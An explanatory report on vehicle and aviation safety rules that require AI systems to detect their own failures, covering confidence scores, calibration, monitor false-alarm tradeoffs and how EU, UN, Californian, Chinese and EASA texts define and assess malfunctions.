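# Safety rules that assume AI systems can detect their own failures

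## What it means for a system to detect its own failure

Self-detection of failure is an automated system's ability to detect, while it is running, that something has gone wrong with it. Railway computers and car electronics have long had this ability in some form, and safety rules rely on it. A rule may require a machine to warn its operator, stop, or hand control to a person when it detects a failure. Such rules now also apply to systems that learn their task from data, such as neural networks that identify pedestrians in camera images. These networks can give a wrong answer without any fault in their hardware or software.

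Take a rule of the form "if a failure is detected, warn the operator". California's requirement for autonomous vehicles has this form: the bill text on LegiScan asks for an alert "if an autonomous technology failure is detected". The duty starts with the detection. A car that misreads a red light and registers nothing wrong owes its driver no warning under such a rule. If warnings come only after detections, then

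P(warning, given a failure) = P(detection, given a failure) × P(warning, given a detected failure).

The rule requires a system to warn whenever it detects a failure, but it doesn't require the system to detect any. A system that detects 80% of its failures and follows the rule perfectly will warn in 80% of them. A system that detects none also follows the rule perfectly, though it never warns. Unless another clause sets a minimum detection rate, the protection depends on how many failures the system happens to detect.

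### Broken parts, outside conditions and wrong outputs

"Failure" in such a rule can mean any of these:

- A fault, meaning an abnormal condition in hardware or software, such as a dead sensor or a corrupted memory cell.
- Conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and light for which the maker designed the system.
- A wrong output while every part works. The cause is then a functional insufficiency, a weakness of design or training.

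The car industry has separate standards for faults (ISO 26262) and for functional insufficiencies (ISO 21448). Functional insufficiencies, as defined in ISO 21448, include both gaps in the specification and limits of technical capability. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces this definition.

Faults are the easiest to find, because the designer knows what a working part looks like. *Integrating Online Safety-related Memory Tests in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Donnarumma, Biondi and colleagues, 2020) describes the methods for railway computers. A routine called MATS+ writes 0 into every memory cell. On a second pass it checks that each cell holds 0 and writes 1, and on a third it checks for 1 and writes 0. A cell stuck at either value fails one of the checks. For data that should never change, the computer can use a checksum, a short number that is calculated from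 the data and comes out different if the data have changed. Railways also run two independent computers on the same job and let a safety-relevant action go ahead only if both agree.

Even here, a fault can go undetected. A cell stuck at 0 has no visible effect while the correct value is 0, so the two computers continue to agree. Periodic tests are meant to find such dormant faults before the other computer develops the same one. On average, the test finds a fault half a test cycle after it arises.

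An ODD check also has a reference, which is the designer's list of permitted conditions. The system can check some of these conditions with a clock or a satellite position, but checking others depends on the same fallible perception it uses to drive. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) includes wrong classification of weather, road and traffic in its catalogue of errors for automated driving systems (hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions).

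A system can also be wrong while inside its operational design domain (ODD). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside but may have too few examples in the training images. The network may also have failed to learn another sign inside the ODD because its developers chose training settings for the best overall score. A perfect ODD check would flag only the Chinese sign.

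A monitor can instead compare each input with the training data and flag unfamiliar ones, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). This can catch the rare sign, but being unfamiliar is different from being misclassified. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of test photographs in steps. At the first step they report, the network's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all those pictures as unfamiliar would have discarded four correct answers for every error.

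That leaves the wrong output from a healthy system. Fu and colleagues show a car turning right at a T-junction. Its camera software detects and tracks a pedestrian, fails to predict that the person will cross, and does not slow down, so the human driver takes over. No part has broken. The same group watched just over ten hours of public road-test videos, comparing the street with the picture on the car's own display, and logged 71 driving scenarios with errors of this general kind. The cars gave no sign of an internal fault when the errors appeared. (A viewer of a video cannot see the diagnostic logs, so this is evidence about what the driver saw and no more.)

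Guérin and colleagues define what a perfect monitor would have to do. Let f(x) be the network's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the true answer. The monitor should output 0 (accept) when f(x) = Ω(x) and 1 (reject) otherwise, so it needs Ω(x). That is available in the laboratory, where people have labelled the images, but not on the road. A component that could supply Ω(x) on the road would make the network unnecessary.

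Running two copies of the system, as railways do, does not help much either, because two copies of one network, given the same image, make the same mistake and agree on it. A second system with a different design or sensor may disagree, which is useful, but the disagreement alone does not reveal which system is wrong. Missed objects are even harder to catch. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) calls them silent, because a network that overlooks a pedestrian reports nothing for another sensor to verify.

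### Confidence scores

Since the truth is missing at run time, a monitor has to work with substitutes, and the cheapest substitute is a number that the network already produces. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of internal features, and its last layer combines those features into one raw score, or logit, for each class. A formula called softmax then converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

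p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier outputs the class with the largest p, and that p is usually used as the confidence score. For example, if the logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "post" are 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with 94% confidence.

The three numbers add up to one because the formula divides by their sum, so they would add up to one even for a picture of something outside the three classes, such as a giraffe. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 leaves the answer as "pedestrian" but raises the confidence from 94% to 99.7%, while halving the original logits lowers it to 74%. The formula doesn't determine which of these percentages matches how often the system is right.

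Training can push a network's confidence upwards. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. This penalty keeps shrinking as the score approaches 1, so training still rewards larger scores after the network has the answer right. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists this among the sources of miscalibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the networks of their time poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models such as ConvNeXt and found them underconfident on ordinary test images.

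Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are correct. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, evaluators sort labelled test answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. A bin with half of all answers, a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90 adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the ECE.

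*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a standard network on small photographs in ten classes. On 1,000 images kept out of training, the network's mean confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 92.4%. Temperature scaling, a common fix that Guo and colleagues recommend, adjusts the confidence without changing the network's answers. It divides all logits by one number, chosen on labelled data to bring confidence closer to accuracy.

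Good calibration alone is not enough for a monitor. A classifier that is right 98% of the time and reports 98% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot identify any of its errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

A monitor needs errors to score lower than correct answers. The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate the two. The curve plots the share of errors the monitor catches against its false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen error scores lower than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation. At 0.5 the score carries no information about correctness (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at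 a new hospital?*, 2026), and the classifier that reports 98% on everything gets exactly 0.5. Gogulapati's network reached 0.923.

To use a score, someone must choose a threshold. In selective prediction, the system accepts answers that score above the threshold and abstains or raises an alarm on the rest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes performance in terms of coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks errors well, lowers the risk too. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the score only has to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, so even a badly calibrated score can work.

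### A worked example

A classifier processes 10,000 inputs and gets 200 wrong. Its monitor catches 80% of the errors and has a false alarm rate of 5%.

The monitor catches 160 of the 200 errors. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs, so 490 of its 650 alarms, about three in four, are false. The system accepts the remaining 9,350 outputs, a coverage of 93.5%, and 40 of these are wrong. The selective risk is therefore 40/9,350, or 0.43%, compared with an error rate of 2% without the monitor.

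The 5% and the three in four describe the same false alarms, first as a share of all correct outputs and then as a share of all alarms. Because correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to one, false alarms on even 5% of them outnumber the errors caught. Improving the classifier increases the share of alarms that are false. If it made 20 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 200, the same monitor would catch 16 and raise 499 false alarms, so 97% of its alarms would be false.

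A stricter threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. The size of this tradeoff depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of errors and of correct answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and a monitor catches 80% of errors while flagging 5% of correct answers. At a stricter threshold, it would catch 95% of errors and flag 20% of correct answers. At a looser one, it would catch 56% and flag 1%. Its AUROC is about 0.96 regardless of the threshold.

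| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors let through | Outputs accepted | Selective risk | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 112 | 98 | 88 | 9,790 | 0.90% | 47% |
| As above | 160 | 490 | 40 | 9,350 | 0.43% | 75% |
| Stricter | 190 | 1,960 | 10 | 7,850 | 0.13% | 91% |

Going from the looser threshold to the middle one adds about eight false alarms for each extra error caught. The next step adds 49. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the harm from a missed error compares with the harm from a needless alarm, and there is an explicit rule for when to abstain given those harms. Needless alarms do harm a driver. If the inputs were camera frames at ten a second, 10,000 of them would pass in under 17 minutes, and the middle threshold would flag 650. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the flags would come in clusters and a designer could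 merge many of them, but most would still be false.

Gogulapati's test found the same pattern in real data, using 10,000 images ranked by softmax confidence, with 708 errors among them. Rejecting the least confident 10% removed 425 errors and 575 correct answers. Rejecting 20% left 98 errors, and rejecting 30% left 43. Getting down to 8 errors required rejecting half of all images, and 86% of the rejected answers were correct. The test covered one training run and used clean images much like the training data, which is a favourable setting.

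Other monitors do somewhat better on false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that raises an alarm when a network's neurons fire in a pattern that never occurred during training. In a test on traffic signs, it flagged 4.58% of inputs, and the network was wrong on a little over half of those.

The 8 errors left at the end of Gogulapati's test are confident errors, meaning wrong outputs with high scores. A system that accepts every high-scoring output passes them on without raising an alarm, so they become silent failures. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a geometric reason why softmax confidence can miss such errors. The score reduces the network's internal features to one number, and near any given input that number responds, to a first approximation, to changes in only one direction. In one model, the features can therefore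 shift in 767 of 768 directions with almost no change in confidence.

All the rates in these examples come from test sets with known answers. In deployment, the operator of the first monitor could check all 650 alarms and learn that 490 were false. But to find the 40 errors the monitor missed, the operator would also have to check the 9,350 outputs it accepted, or wait for an error to cause harm.

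## What road vehicle rules require a car to notice about itself

California's statute imposes a duty when a car has detected a failure. The European Union goes further and requires driverless vehicles to detect their failures. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, the certificate a vehicle model needs before its maker can sell it. The regulation covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, such as shuttles within a set area, lorries on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves in a garage. It has since been amended, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, so a manufacturer applying now would have to check each clause of the 2022 text against that version.

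### The duties in the EU text

Annex II of the 2022 text contains the performance requirements. Under point 3.1, the automated driving system (ADS) must recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the ODD. The manufacturer sets the boundaries, but the conditions the ADS must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and type of road. When it reaches a boundary, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition.

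Point 4.1, which covers problems inside the vehicle, requires the ADS to "detect and respond to" malfunctioning behaviour. The ADS must "self-diagnose faults and failures" (4.1.1) and "evaluate its ability to fulfil the entire DDT" (4.1.2). The DDT, or dynamic driving task, is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres.

If a failure prevents the ADS from driving, the vehicle must stop with a minimal risk manoeuvre. After a major failure it must also warn the occupants, any remote operator and other road users "immediately upon detection". Like California's rule, this requires a warning only once the system has detected the failure. But the EU text first requires the system to self-diagnose, so it regulates detection as well as warning.

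Annex II sets no minimum for that chance. The wording is absolute ("shall self-diagnose"), but no real diagnostic finds every fault. The Commission leaves the question of how many missed faults are acceptable to the manufacturer's safety evidence and the authority that reviews it.

The prescribed response also suits some failures better than others. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², although the regulation permits harder braking after a severe failure. Braking steadily at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 60 km/h takes about 4.2 seconds and 35 metres to stop. Such a gradual stop is reasonable if one camera fails and others still cover the road.

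An overlooked pedestrian leaves less time. For road users who cut in or start to cross, the regulation requires the ADS to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a threshold. The figures in its table follow this formula:

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration (6 m/s² if everyone on board is seated and belted), ρ is the 0.1 seconds needed to start emergency braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds needed to reach full deceleration. At 60 km/h the result is 1.64 seconds, or 27 metres. If a monitor flags the missed pedestrian later than that, the brakes can't prevent the impact. Self-diagnosis followed by a gentle stop suits lasting failures, such as a dead sensor, but a wrong output that lasts two seconds may be over, or may have killed someone, before the car has stopped.

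### Does a misread pedestrian count as a malfunction?

Suppose a car in good order is driving on a dry road at noon, with all its sensors working and no boundary of its operational design domain nearby. Its network classifies a pedestrian as a post with 94% confidence, and the car drives on. Whether the regulation requires the automated driving system to detect this error depends on the definitions in Article 2.

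| Term | Meaning in Article 2, shortened | Does the misread pedestrian fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An abnormal condition, in hardware or software, that can cause a failure | Hard to argue, since the network is in the state in which its maker released it |
| Failure | The end of an intended behaviour because of a fault | Not without a fault |
| Malfunctioning behaviour | A failure, or unintended behaviour, with respect to the design intent | Arguable |
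| Functional safety | No unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Operational safety | No unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, disturbances such as fog, or foreseeable misuse | Yes, since missed detection is one of the examples |

A lawyer for the manufacturer would argue from point 4.1.1 that the ADS has no duty to detect that it has missed a pedestrian. That point requires the ADS to diagnose faults and failures, but a failure needs a fault, and the network has none. The Commission put missed detection under operational safety, whose hazards arise "without system faults". It also treats failed components as failure scenarios, but groups operational insufficiencies with rare events and heavy rain under critical scenarios. Point 4 itself is headed "DDT under failure scenarios". On this narrow reading, the ADS must still detect the pedestrian,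 because point 1.2 requires it to detect and respond to other road users, and the manufacturer must show that the risk from missed pedestrians is acceptable.

The wide reading starts from point 4.1, which concerns malfunctioning behaviour. That term includes "unintended behaviour", and classifying a pedestrian as a post is unintended. Point 4.1.2 also supports this reading, because the driving task, as Article 2 defines it, includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects. An ADS that tests its wiring but never its recognition has evaluated only part of its ability to perform the "entire" task.

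The definition of functional safety counts against the wide reading. If a missed detection were malfunctioning behaviour, it would fall under both functional safety and operational safety, and there would be much less reason to separate the two. Even if missed detections are excluded, "unintended behaviour" still covers other cases, such as a software bug that makes the car brake for no reason without ending any intended behaviour.

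The narrow reading is therefore stronger for point 4.1.1 and for a single misread object. Point 4.1.2 is harder to limit to faults. Low sun can blind a camera even when no part has failed, and an ADS that kept driving at full speed without checking for this would hardly have evaluated its ability to drive.

The two readings differ less in practice. No real monitor catches every wrong output, so an authority that applied the wide reading literally could approve no vehicle. It would have to accept monitors that catch some share of the errors, and the regulation gives no figure for that share. Under the narrow reading, it would similarly have to decide how many pedestrians the detector may miss. The readings still differ on whether the manufacturer needs a run-time monitor for perception, since a sufficiently good detector is enough under the narrow reading but not under the wide one.

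### The UN regulations of 2026

The EU regulation covers a few uses of driverless vehicles, but two newer United Nations texts apply much more widely. WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted both at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is its counterpart under a separate agreement whose members include the United States.

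Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. Under the GTR, each country begins its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law, and a country that decides it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written notice with the reason. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains this procedure in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which also requests comments on whether the proposed requirements are technologically feasible.

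Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of Regulation No. 185 refers to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". These words have no distinct meanings there, and the experts who drafted guidance on the regulation had to settle how to read them. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would treat the three words as one idea: any failure in the ADS's capability to perform the driving task within its ODD. It lists three kinds of trouble:

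- warning signals from other systems
- "faults without warning signals a driver would perceive"
- faults within the ADS itself

The general formula depends on capability and does not mention a broken part, so it could include the misread pedestrian. But every item on the list is a warning signal or a fault, which suggests a narrower reading. A manufacturer could also argue that a system that misreads one pedestrian is still capable of driving. The guidance would make the wider reading easier to defend than it is under the EU text, but it would not settle the question.

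The guidance is not yet final. GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, sent it forward for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The version for the November session is dated 13 November. Even if adopted, the guidance would have limited force, because it explains the requirements "without introducing new obligations" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An approval authority could rely on it to interpret paragraph 6.1.4.2, but the duty itself has to come from the regulation.

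In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom listed reasons for a car to enter a "mitigated risk condition", the term in the UN papers for the safe stopped state. The reasons were collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the ODD, and failed handovers to a person (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The list covers a wrong output inside the ODD only if it leads to a collision. The paper was a list of open questions and may not be exhaustive, but the omission fits the narrow reading.

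Learned driving systems make it harder to distinguish a fault from an error. In an end-to-end system, one AI model performs the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions, so there may be no separate pedestrian detector whose output an engineer could compare with its specification. Japan told the working group in October 2026 that such systems raise problems of reproducibility and of finding root causes after accidents. It has since collected the views of governments and industry. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the common view was that Regulation No. 185 generally fits end-to-end systems and that they should not be a special case. If so, the question of what counts as a "malfunction" remains unresolved for these vehicles too, where it is hardest to answer.

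The older UN Regulation No. 157 is narrower, covering only automated lane-keeping systems. The Commission used Regulation No. 157's parameters for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways in the EU rule. In September 2026, GRVA adopted amendments to the regulation's provisions on manufacturers' safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Safety management is also central to Regulation No. 185.

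All these rules treat an ADS differently from driver assistance, in which a person watches the road throughout. The UN rule on driver assistance, in the version on EUR-Lex, explains that only an ADS may permit the driver to disengage from driving, because an ADS is by definition capable of managing all situations reasonably expected in its ODD. If an ADS misreads a pedestrian, then, the person who might have caught the error may not be watching the road.

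### California and China

Under California's Vehicle Code, as set out in the California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), the system must follow the alert by requiring the operator to take control, or the vehicle must be capable of stopping completely if the operator doesn't or can't. The section defines "autonomous technology", "operator" and other terms but not "failure", so a court or the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could count a misread pedestrian as one. Even then, the system would have to alert the operator only if it detected the failure. The May 2024 draft of the same bill proposed quarterly counts of cars stopping on public roads. A stop would count if the car had detected that its ability to drive was impaired, or if an operator had failed to take over when asked.

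The California DMV's 2026 regulations, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, still require a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles satisfy the statute. The manufacturer must now also submit a description of a safety case, with evidence on functional safety, "safety of the intended function", artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Safety of the intended function is the subject of ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, so perception errors fall within the evidence the DMV receives.

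The DMV's provisions on weather come closest to requiring an explanation of how a system detects trouble. A manufacturer must describe how the system identifies weather that degrades performance enough to require a minimal risk condition. It must also describe how the ADS reacts outside its ODD, so for weather the description covers both detection and reaction. The clause on failures that would endanger people requires a description only of how the vehicle reaches a controlled stop.

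California also relies on a person to notice failures in some vehicles. At SAE Level 3, a standard category of automation, a "fallback-ready user" sits in the driver's seat and must be receptive to requests to take over and to "evident" system failures. The user would notice a burst tyre, but if the car misreads a pedestrian as a post, nothing in the cabin shows the error, and the user, who does not have to watch the road, may not see the pedestrian either.

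China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, a Level 3 vehicle performing a minimal risk manoeuvre must be able to change lanes, should aim to stop at the roadside, and may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the user can reactivate the system only after restarting the powertrain. One trigger for the manoeuvre is the user failing to take over, which a car can detect by monitoring the controls.

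These provisions cover how the car reacts to a failure, which is simpler to specify than how it detects one. In January 2026, China's representative told GRVA that the national rule builds on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Questions about what the UN texts mean by faults and malfunctions may therefore matter in China too.

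### How manufacturers show compliance

An EU approval authority bases its assessment on traffic scenarios, the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management, physical tests, simulations, and reports from vehicles in service. GTR 26 similarly combines safety management, a safety case, virtual, track and road testing, and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Some of these methods are better than others at revealing a silent perception error.

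| Method | What the assessor examines | Can it reveal a confident misdetection? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated component failure | The response to a known fault | Only by accident |
| Track test | Behaviour towards a known obstacle | Yes, in the situations tested |
| Computer simulation | Behaviour in many artificial scenes | Yes, if the artificial sensor data mislead the network as real data would |
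| Safety case | The manufacturer's argument and evidence | Yes, if the manufacturer measured such errors |
| In-service reporting | Events that vehicles record or people report | Mostly after a collision or a close call |

Simulated component failures test the duty in 4.1.1 directly. An engineer might unplug a camera or corrupt a signal, then check whether the ADS detects the fault and stops the car. Because the assessor chooses the faults in advance, the resulting detection rate covers only faults that someone thought of. Unplugging a component can't simulate a weakness in a perception network's training.

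An assessor can expose a perception error on a test track because they know where the obstacle is. Under the EU rule, an automated driving system travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h. If the detector misses the dummy pedestrian, the car hits it. But this tests the detector, and a car could pass every run without a monitor for its own errors. To test the monitor, the assessor would have to find scenes in which the detector fails and check whether the monitor raises an alarm.

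Track tests also involve few runs. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in a thousand in some situation, and the assessor runs that situation 20 times. The chance of seeing no miss is 0.999^20, or 98%. Twenty passes would rule out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 14%. Simulation allows far more runs, but a rendered pedestrian may not affect the network in the same way as a real one, so the Commission requires an assessment of the simulation tools' credibility.

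Reports from service cover the widest range of conditions, but only certain events start a record. The EU regulation lists 17 occurrences that an ADS must record, including the start of emergency operation, a minimal risk manoeuvre, an ADS failure and involvement in a "detected collision". If the car never detects a pedestrian, who then jumps clear, none of these may occur. If the car detects the pedestrian late and brakes hard, the record will show emergency operation, but somebody still has to work out that a late detection caused it. The Commission's definition of in-service monitoring includes data from other sources, so a manufacturer could also use complaints, police reports or footage from other cameras.

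California's rules have a similar limit. An applicant for a deployment permit must report collisions and certain braking events from the previous year. Applicants with Level 3 systems must also report system failures, and those with Level 4 or 5 systems must also report cases in which the vehicle became immobile. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has nine codes for the cause of a failure, including software, hardware, weather, construction and loss of communication, but none for a perception error. A manufacturer could code a perception error as a software issue and explain it in the description, but a count of the codes would not separate it from program crashes and other bugs.

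Better indicators may help, since they can reveal danger that no fault code registers. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of two measures on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832 (0.5 would be chance). But calculating either measure requires the other road user's position. If the car relies on its own perception, it cannot calculate them for a pedestrian its network has missed. An independent sensor or a later analysis of the raw recordings would have to supply the position.

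Cars under these rules do not learn while driving, so a known weakness stays in the fleet until the manufacturer releases new software. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, also summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, explains that retraining produces a new version of the system, which must be validated again before an update.

### Why regulators rely on safety cases

The safety case is the main way to answer the question that the definitions leave open. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair from Japan told WP.29 in March 2026 that fixed pass-or-fail tests matter less in the new UN rules than safety management, the safety case and reports from vehicles in service.

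Regulators have good reasons for this. In recital 5 of its regulation, the Commission explains that the systems are complex, so tests need to be supplemented with the manufacturer's documentation. A campus shuttle and a motorway lorry also have different ODDs and meet different hazards, so a single pass mark would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others. Developers could also train their systems to pass a fixed list of test scenes, and good results on the list might not carry over to the road.

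For market introduction, the EU regulation suggests an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, a fleet must drive about 30 million hours without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it meets this criterion. A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years. California requires most applicants to complete at least 50,000 test miles, which is 2,000 hours at an average of 25 mph. Road testing before approval therefore cannot practicably show directly that vehicles meet the criterion, so a regulator needs an argument that combines component data, simulations, track tests and road miles.

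The reason is also diplomatic, because the UN texts have to serve both countries where an authority approves each vehicle model and countries where manufacturers certify their own. The car industry's representative praised the result in March 2026 for bridging the two regimes. In October the Netherlands proposed extending the approach to AI itself, through a management system for training data, development, validation and monitoring. According to the proposal, this would avoid both product-specific AI tests and a new approval for every model update.

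The drawback of a safety case is that its author chooses what evidence to collect. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art where these are available. The authority reviews the argument through targeted spot checks and tests. For the misread pedestrian, a useful safety case would state how often the detector misses people in each condition, what share of those misses a monitor catches in time, and how many false alarms it raises. Neither Annex II nor California's statute requires these three figures. A reviewer with enough expertise can ask for them, and the DMV may call in outside experts and request more information. Without such a request, the manufacturer may submit a thorough account of fault diagnosis but just one overall accuracy figure for perception.

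A regulator could keep the safety case, leave its argument to the manufacturer, and also require the car to detect a minimum share of its own failures, at a stated false alarm rate, on scenes the manufacturer has not seen. The scenes would need regular replacement, and the result would provide little evidence about other conditions. But it would quantify the first factor in P(warning, given a failure), which the existing duty to self-diagnose leaves unspecified.

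The UN working groups have begun to look at gaps of this kind. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It asked whether the section on assessment should be kept, changed or removed. The Commission's October outlook on testing lists testing safety cases and generating evidence for them among the items that need further consideration. The group responsible for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

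## What rules for aircraft, medical devices, weapons and government chatbots require

The vehicle rules leave open whether a car needs a monitor for its own perception. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does call for such a monitor in aircraft, but so far only in guidance and draft rules. Its guidance sets no maximum share of failures that a system may miss, and neither do the main American and European texts on medical devices, weapons and government chatbots. These texts differ on who has to notice a failure and whether anyone can enforce that duty.

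### Aviation

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024, covers two levels of system. Level 1 systems assist a person, for instance by suggesting an airport to divert to. Level 2 systems also take decisions or actions under a person's oversight. The objectives are for the applicant, the company seeking approval, which should design the system to:

- indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty (objective EXP-04)
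- check that inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution (EXP-05)
- check that outputs stay within specified performance limits (EXP-06) and at the specified level of confidence (EXP-07)
- diagnose a failure and give the user the relevant information (HF-31)

Users should also learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19).

Range and distribution need different checks. Suppose a camera system that finds the runway was trained on approaches of which 2% took place at dusk. If an airline uses it on a route where 60% of approaches are at dusk, every picture is within the permitted range of light, but the distribution has shifted. A range check needs only one picture, but detecting a shift in distribution requires many pictures.

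EASA also counts wrong outputs as failures more clearly than the EU vehicle regulation does. Its concept paper suggests estimating the probability of a component's failure modes from its out-of-sample error (the error rate on inputs that were not in the training data), so a network can fail even when no part of it is broken.

The applicant can estimate this error by adding a margin, the generalisation gap, to the error on the training data. If the training error is 1% and the gap is at most 0.5 percentage points, the out-of-sample error is at most 1.5%. EASA cautions that such figures are averages. An error rate of 1.5% could mean 0.5% in 95% of cases and 20.5% in the other 5%, so the paper suggests looking for regions of the ODD where errors cluster.

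These requirements concern how often the system fails. The applicant should also evaluate the "associated detection means" for each failure mode, but the paper sets no target for how often the system detects its failures. EXP-04 also doesn't require confidence to be lower for errors than for correct answers, so a network that gave every output the same high confidence would technically comply. An assessor could still object, but would have to rely on judgement.

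EASA expects checking the ODD to be fairly simple when the input is a short table of sensor values and much more complicated for images, where it suggests out-of-distribution detection. Showing that testing has covered the whole ODD also gets harder as the number of operating conditions grows. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small cells, or hypercubes, and check each for data and stable behaviour. Ten conditions, each split into ten intervals, produce ten billion cells. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes proving such complete coverage as a significant engineering hurdle.

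EASA partly makes up for these gaps by limiting what the systems may do. It will initially refuse machine learning in on-board items that need assurance level A or B, the two highest, which are for the most safety-critical functions. Where an applicant can't fully explain or verify a model, EASA also suggests adding a monitor that disables the learned system when its output looks wrong and hands over to a conventional backup. This limits the damage from failures that the monitor catches.

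The concept paper is not binding by itself, and its foreword describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects, so a manufacturer could have to address its objectives before any formal rule exists.

EASA is developing formal rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA's terms of reference, the work builds on the second issue of the concept paper. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the consultation was due to close in February 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) described plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September,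 according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent. A warning under EXP-19 is of little use if nobody receives it, so a fully autonomous aircraft would have to act on its own diagnosis.

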